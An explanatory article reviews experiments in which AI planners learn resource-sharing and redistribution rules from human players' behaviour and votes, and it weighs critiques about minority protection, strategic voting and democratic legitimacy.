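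The planner then played simulated games with the imitation players, adjusting its offers to maximise the coins that all players kept over 40 rounds. The imitation players closely predicted the earnings and inequality of new human groups, even under a rule absent from their training data.

In their review of such methods, Tacchetti and colleagues note that a model that imitates past behaviour can miss a shift of the whole group from one equilibrium to another. Their example is the telephone, which people adopted much faster once enough others had one. A planner that tried a very different rule could cause such a shift without its simulations predicting it.

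### Brief exclusion and a second chance

The learned planner often stopped making offers to players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, after which it made them a generous offer, presumably to coax them back. It was harsher when the pool was low and made more equal offers when the pool was nearly full. When Koster and colleagues fed it false information about the pool in simulations, its generosity depended on the false figure.

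The planner's objective didn't require any of this leniency. One reliable player who received all 200 coins and kept 29 per cent would earn 57 coins a round, exactly as much as four players sharing the pool would earn between them, so an objective that adds up earnings scores the two equally. The planner's relatively equal outcomes therefore came from how these participants behaved, and with a different population the same objective might lead it to favour a single recipient.

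Another learned planner was lenient towards people who failed to cooperate. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained it to recommend which group members should be connected. By the end of the game, people cooperated 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose connections never changed. Earlier strategies separated defectors from cooperators, but this planner tried to bring defectors back into cooperation.

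### The simpler rule that players preferred

The common-pool planner's policy was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a formula that imitates its main habit. If the pool holds R coins, a player is offered

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of last round's returns), with w = (R/200)²²

When the pool is full, w is 1 and every player gets the same offer. The exponent of 22, which earned the most with the imitation players, makes w fall quickly as the pool shrinks. The table shows the offer to a player who returned nothing in the previous round.

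| Coins in the pool | w | Offer to the player |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players can return only whole coins, so an offer of 0.07 effectively excludes the player who receives it. The other players then refill the pool, and once it is nearly full, the excluded player gets another chance.

In a second experiment, groups earned more under both this formula and the learned planner than under proportional offers. Koster and colleagues found no difference in earnings between the formula and the planner, and the formula produced more equal results. They then retrained the planner on 990 games. In a third experiment, groups earned more under the retrained planner than under the formula, but the results were again less equal.

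Players nevertheless preferred the formula. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. This may be partly because the instructions explained the formula in plain words, while those playing with the learned planner were told only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. It is therefore unclear how much of the preference was for the formula itself.

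A fourth experiment suggests that explanation alone can't make up for a bad rule. Groups played three games in a row, and the groups that received proportional offers also read that the pool would last if everyone kept 29 per cent. Their earnings still fell from the first game to the third, while earnings under the retrained planner rose.

On these results, a designer who cares only about total earnings should choose the retrained planner, and one who also values equality may prefer the formula. Participants also rated the formula higher, but the planner's objective included only coins, not their approval.

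### Putting sharing rules to a vote

In the earlier Democratic AI study, Koster and colleagues made approval the objective by training a planner to win votes. The study used the common-fund game, and the planner decided how to share the proceeds. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three received the same amount as one another, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group.

The learned rule competed with three others. Strict egalitarian sharing divides the fund equally. Libertarian sharing pays each player 1.6 times what they gave. Liberal egalitarian sharing divides the fund according to the fraction of their coins each player gave, on the principle that people should be held responsible for their choices but not for what they started with.

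Suppose the players have 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The richest gives 2 and the others give everything, so the fund grows from 14 coins to 22.4.

| Rule | Payout to the richest | Payout to each of the others | Richest ends with | Each of the others ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 5.6 | 5.6 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| Libertarian | 3.2 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.4 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
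| Learned rule | almost nothing | about 7.5 | about 8 | about 7.5 |

The learned rule broadly follows liberal egalitarian sharing but pays almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half of their coins. The figures in its row are estimates based on this description.

Sharing by fractions can discourage the richest player. If all four give everything in this example, liberal egalitarian sharing pays each of them 8.8 coins, but the richest could have kept 10 by giving nothing. In the study's first experiment, when the others had 2 or 4 coins, the richest player's contributions under this rule did not rise over time, while the poorer players quickly learned to give more.

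Groups compared two rules by playing ten rounds under each. Nobody told them how either rule worked, so they had to learn from experience. They then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for more money.

| Opponent | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian sharing | 66.2% |
| Libertarian sharing | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian sharing | 54.5% |
| Planner trained with rational simulated players | 57.2% |
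| Human referees | 62.4% |

When endowments were unequal, the planner trained with rational players paid mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. When everyone started with the same amount, this planner and the one trained with imitations of people were about equally popular, so imitating people mattered most in unequal groups.

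The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote. They responded less to what people gave and did too little to reward poorer players who gave generously. This comparison covered only groups in which one player had 10 coins and the other three had 4 each.

Liberal egalitarian sharing was the hardest rule for the learned rule to beat. The learned rule's vote share against it fell as inequality grew, from 64.5 per cent when everyone had 10 coins to 54.5 per cent when the poorer players had 8 or 6, and 47.4 per cent in the most unequal conditions. Koster and colleagues report no reliable difference in those conditions, but their test was one-sided, so it could detect a lead for the learned rule but not one for liberal egalitarian sharing.

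The best of those three results provides little evidence about the choice between theories of justice. If everyone has the same endowment, giving a larger fraction is the same as giving more coins, so liberal egalitarian and libertarian sharing are the same rule. The overall figure of 54.5 per cent also depends on how many groups played with each endowment, which the experimenters chose.

### What the planner counted as a vote

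Koster and colleagues argue that their approach relieves researchers of having to choose an objective, since the voters choose it. But the planner needed far more votes for training than people could supply, so it maximised predicted votes. In pilot experiments, the best predictor was a player's total payout divided by their endowment. If d is the difference in this figure between rules A and B, the assumed probability of voting for A is

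1/(1 + e^(−1.4d))

Suppose rule A pays a player 2 coins more than rule B over the whole game. A player with an endowment of 2 coins a round has an 80 per cent chance of voting for A, and one with an endowment of 10 coins a round has a 57 per cent chance. When a vote is close, a coin paid to the poorer player adds five times as much to the planner's score. The formula therefore works much like a welfare function that weights people by the inverse of their endowment, although the designers chose it to predict votes, not to express a view about fairness.

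The formula also leaves out the coins that players keep. In the example with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the richest player loses 1.2 coins a round by giving everything instead of nothing under liberal egalitarian sharing. The formula counts the payout of 8.8 coins as a gain and predicts an almost certain vote for the rule that produced it. A planner trained this way has some incentive to encourage contributions even from players who would be better off keeping their coins.

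These features don't undermine the results of the elections, because real people cast the final votes. Koster and colleagues also got similar policies when they changed the steepness of the formula. But other ways of predicting votes might have led the planner to a different rule, perhaps one that people would have liked better.

It is also unclear whether the real votes reflected self-interest, a sense of fairness or both, because players knew whether they were rich or poor and expected to earn money under the winning rule. In *A matter of principle or a matter of money* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2026), people rated the fairness of a redistribution scheme before and after learning what their tokens were worth in real money. The scheme stayed the same, but once people knew, they generally rated redistributions that brought them more income as fairer. If Koster and colleagues had asked for votes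 before assigning endowments, the votes would have been closer to the impartial choice that Harsanyi and Rawls had in mind.

The voters were users of crowdsourcing platforms in Britain and the United States. A different population might have preferred another rule, and someone still has to decide whose votes should count.

### Elections against copies of itself

The Democratic AI planner trained against liberal egalitarian sharing, which a tournament with simulated voters had found to be the strongest rule in a large family of blends of the three traditional ones. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for such rivals by having the planner compete with copies of itself.

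The first groups played two games under the same untrained rule and voted for the game they preferred. The games therefore differed only in what the players did. A model learned from these votes which features of a game people liked. The planner then trained against copies of itself to win the votes that the model predicted, and new groups played under the improved rule. Balaguer and colleagues repeated these steps until further training brought almost no more simulated votes, which took seven cycles and 1,656 participants.

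The method also drops the formula based on payout and endowment. Its voting model receives every player's endowments, contributions and payouts, and learns from the votes how much each matters. The model is still a weighted sum, so it can't represent, for example, a voter who cares about equality only when everybody has contributed.

People's behaviour changed as the rule improved, so models trained on early groups predicted later groups less and less well. This is why the method keeps collecting new data. It still used only about a quarter as many games as Democratic AI and arrived at a similar rule. In groups where the poorer players had 8 coins, a rich player who gave nothing while the others gave 2 coins each received about 17 per cent of the fund after four cycles and 6.1 per cent after seven.

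In a final test with new players, the learned rule won 54.3 per cent of votes against liberal egalitarian sharing. The p-value was just under 0.06, so the evidence that people preferred it is suggestive at best. Tacchetti and colleagues later describe the rule as more popular than strong human designs, a stronger claim than this result supports. The learned rule's similarity to the Democratic AI rule is better evidence that the method works, because the two planners trained against different opponents.

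When training starts from nothing, the first participants have to live under a rule that nobody has yet improved. In a game this means a smaller bonus, but an untrained tax policy could ruin people. Balaguer and colleagues suggest training on simulated data first and ruling out harmful policies in advance, which would bring back some of the designers' own judgement.

### Voting on the objective first

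A group could instead vote on what the planner should aim for and leave the policy to the planner. *Position: Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that works this way. People report their values, a voting rule turns the reports into a welfare function, and the planner looks for the policy that maximises it. People vote again after some time, so the objective can change with the economy.

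Their example is a game in which agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents strip an area bare. The planner taxes apples and shares the revenue equally. Its objective is

η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the worst-off agent)

and η is the average selfishness of the agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one tax policy yields 100 apples in total and 5 for the worst-off agent, while another yields 80 and 15. The first policy is better if η is above one third. With selfishness spread evenly between 0 and 1, η would be about 0.5 and the planner would choose the first.

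The link between selfishness and total output is questionable, because a selfish agent who expects to be the poorest would want the planner to raise the minimum. Adding agents usually increases the total but not the minimum, so the same η would favour output more strongly in a larger group. The example illustrates how the parts of the framework fit together, and the paper reports no experimental results for it.

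Voting on objectives is more demanding than voting on rules people have tried. The players in Democratic AI knew how much each rule had paid them. Someone choosing between total output and the minimum has to guess which policies each objective would lead to, and may be surprised by the result. On the other hand, voters who haven't seen the policies may find it harder to vote for whatever benefits them.

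### Majorities that outvote a minority

A planner that maximises votes may gain little by helping people whose votes it can't win. Suppose it divides 100 coins among four people. Giving three of them 33 coins each and the fourth only 1 would beat an equal split by three votes to one.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider it less serious in their game, where the minority is the richest player. They chose endowments to resemble real incomes, and in most societies the rich are outnumbered. In their summary for DeepMind, they add that researchers still need to work out how to trade off the wishes of majorities and minorities.

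The reply assumes that it matters less if a majority harms a rich minority, which libertarians would dispute. It also leaves out poor minorities. The failure of the planner trained with rational players suggests that the richest player's real protection was the ability to stop contributing. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, that player controls 45 per cent of the coins that could go into the fund. With endowments of 10, 10, 10 and 2, the poor player would control 6 per cent, and could neither win the vote nor do much damage by withdrawing. Koster and colleagues did not test such groups.

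They suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out one way to do this for AI systems that make many decisions affecting several people. The system maximises total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose.

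For example, suppose policy A gives three people 6 units of utility each and takes 10 from a fourth, while policy B gives all four people 1 unit each. The totals are 8 and 4, so a planner that adds up utilities would always choose A. If nobody may lose more than 2 units on average, the planner can choose A in at most 27 per cent of its decisions and must choose B in the rest. This limits the fourth person's loss but lowers the average total from 8 to about 5.1.

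Somebody must still choose the limit and the starting point for measuring losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure losses relative to a system that chooses at random among the available options. Their method also assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed, so a harm missing from the list would not count.

If a majority can choose the planner's objective, it can choose one that disregards the minority. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that their framework doesn't have to use majority rule and could therefore avoid this problem. Whether it does depends on the voting rule, which they leave open.

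### Whether people vote honestly

In Democratic AI, the chance that a group would play under a rule again equalled the rule's share of the four players' votes. If three players voted for one rule, the group had a 75 per cent chance of playing under it and a 25 per cent chance of playing under the other. Each vote raised the chance of that player's choice by 25 percentage points, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

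This lottery is a form of random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it is strategyproof in their setting, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. They prove the same for rules that hold a separate vote on each decision and count only which option people prefer, not how strongly.

Ignoring strength of preference stops people from exaggerating, but it can lower total welfare. If three people each prefer X by 1 unit and a fourth prefers Y by 10, total utility is higher under Y, but a majority vote would choose X. Random dictatorship would choose Y only a quarter of the time.

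Exaggeration could be a problem in the apple-picking example, because extreme reports shift an average. Suppose five people want η to be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.48. The person who wants 0.6 can raise it to 0.56 by reporting 1. The median would be 0.4 in both cases, so this false report would not change it.

Even an honest election can give people reasons to mislead a planner that learns from it. A voter who likes the present rule might vote against it in the hope that the next version will favour them more. Rich players might give less so that the planner learns that taxing them is counterproductive. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will be used for training may try to sway the final policy, and that the process is not guaranteed to withstand this. Koster and colleagues tried to prevent people from taking part in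 Democratic AI more than once, so their participants had little to gain from influencing later versions, unlike citizens who would live under the next policy.

### Deliberation and legitimacy

The political theorists Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling this method democratic and describe it instead as experimental economics combined with machine learning. In their view, democracy also requires leaders who make strategic decisions and answer to voters, organisations that represent different groups, and public debate. Debate can change what people want, whereas an algorithm that adds up preferences takes them as given.

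The objection fits the experiments well. Players in Democratic AI couldn't discuss the rules, propose one of their own or hear why anyone else disagreed. They could only choose between two rules that somebody else had selected. A player who first thought that the rich should pay more might have changed their mind after hearing that the richest player would stop contributing, or a player might have changed their mind in the opposite direction.

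Tacchetti and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that training on votes "affords only a limited version of democracy" in substance, though they hope that language models may help people reach agreement through discussion. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM* argues that this would probably not be enough, because tools for AI-assisted deliberation put only part of the underlying theory into practice and so risk diluting democracy in the same way as Democratic AI. It adds that technology can support discussion but cannot replace the slow and messy work of people dealing with one another.

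Sætra and colleagues also worry that if governments came to rely on such systems, the companies with the data, computers and expertise to build them could gain so much influence that the result would be closer to oligarchy. A fair vote among participants doesn't remove this danger, because the company still decides which rules to put to the vote, whom to recruit and when to stop training.

Koster and colleagues reply that they see their method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to adopt or reject, not as a proposal for government by AI. This gives the final decision to people whom voters can remove. But a policy's authority would then come from the ordinary political process, and winning 66 per cent of votes in an experiment would only be evidence that people might like the policy.

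For that process to work, representatives and voters have to understand what they are being offered. Koster and colleagues gave the Democratic AI planner no memory, partly so that they could chart its whole policy in terms of what each player gives and receives. Without memory, the planner also couldn't track individuals. The common-pool planner did have a memory, and there the formula served as the explanation. The formula produced slightly lower earnings than the retrained planner, but that may be acceptable for a rule that people can read and argue about.

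The experiments did not test whether people's acceptance of a rule depends on who designed it. Players in Democratic AI did not know whether a human or an AI was sharing out the fund. Koster and colleagues note that some players might have preferred the human referees if they had known who they were, even though most voted against them.
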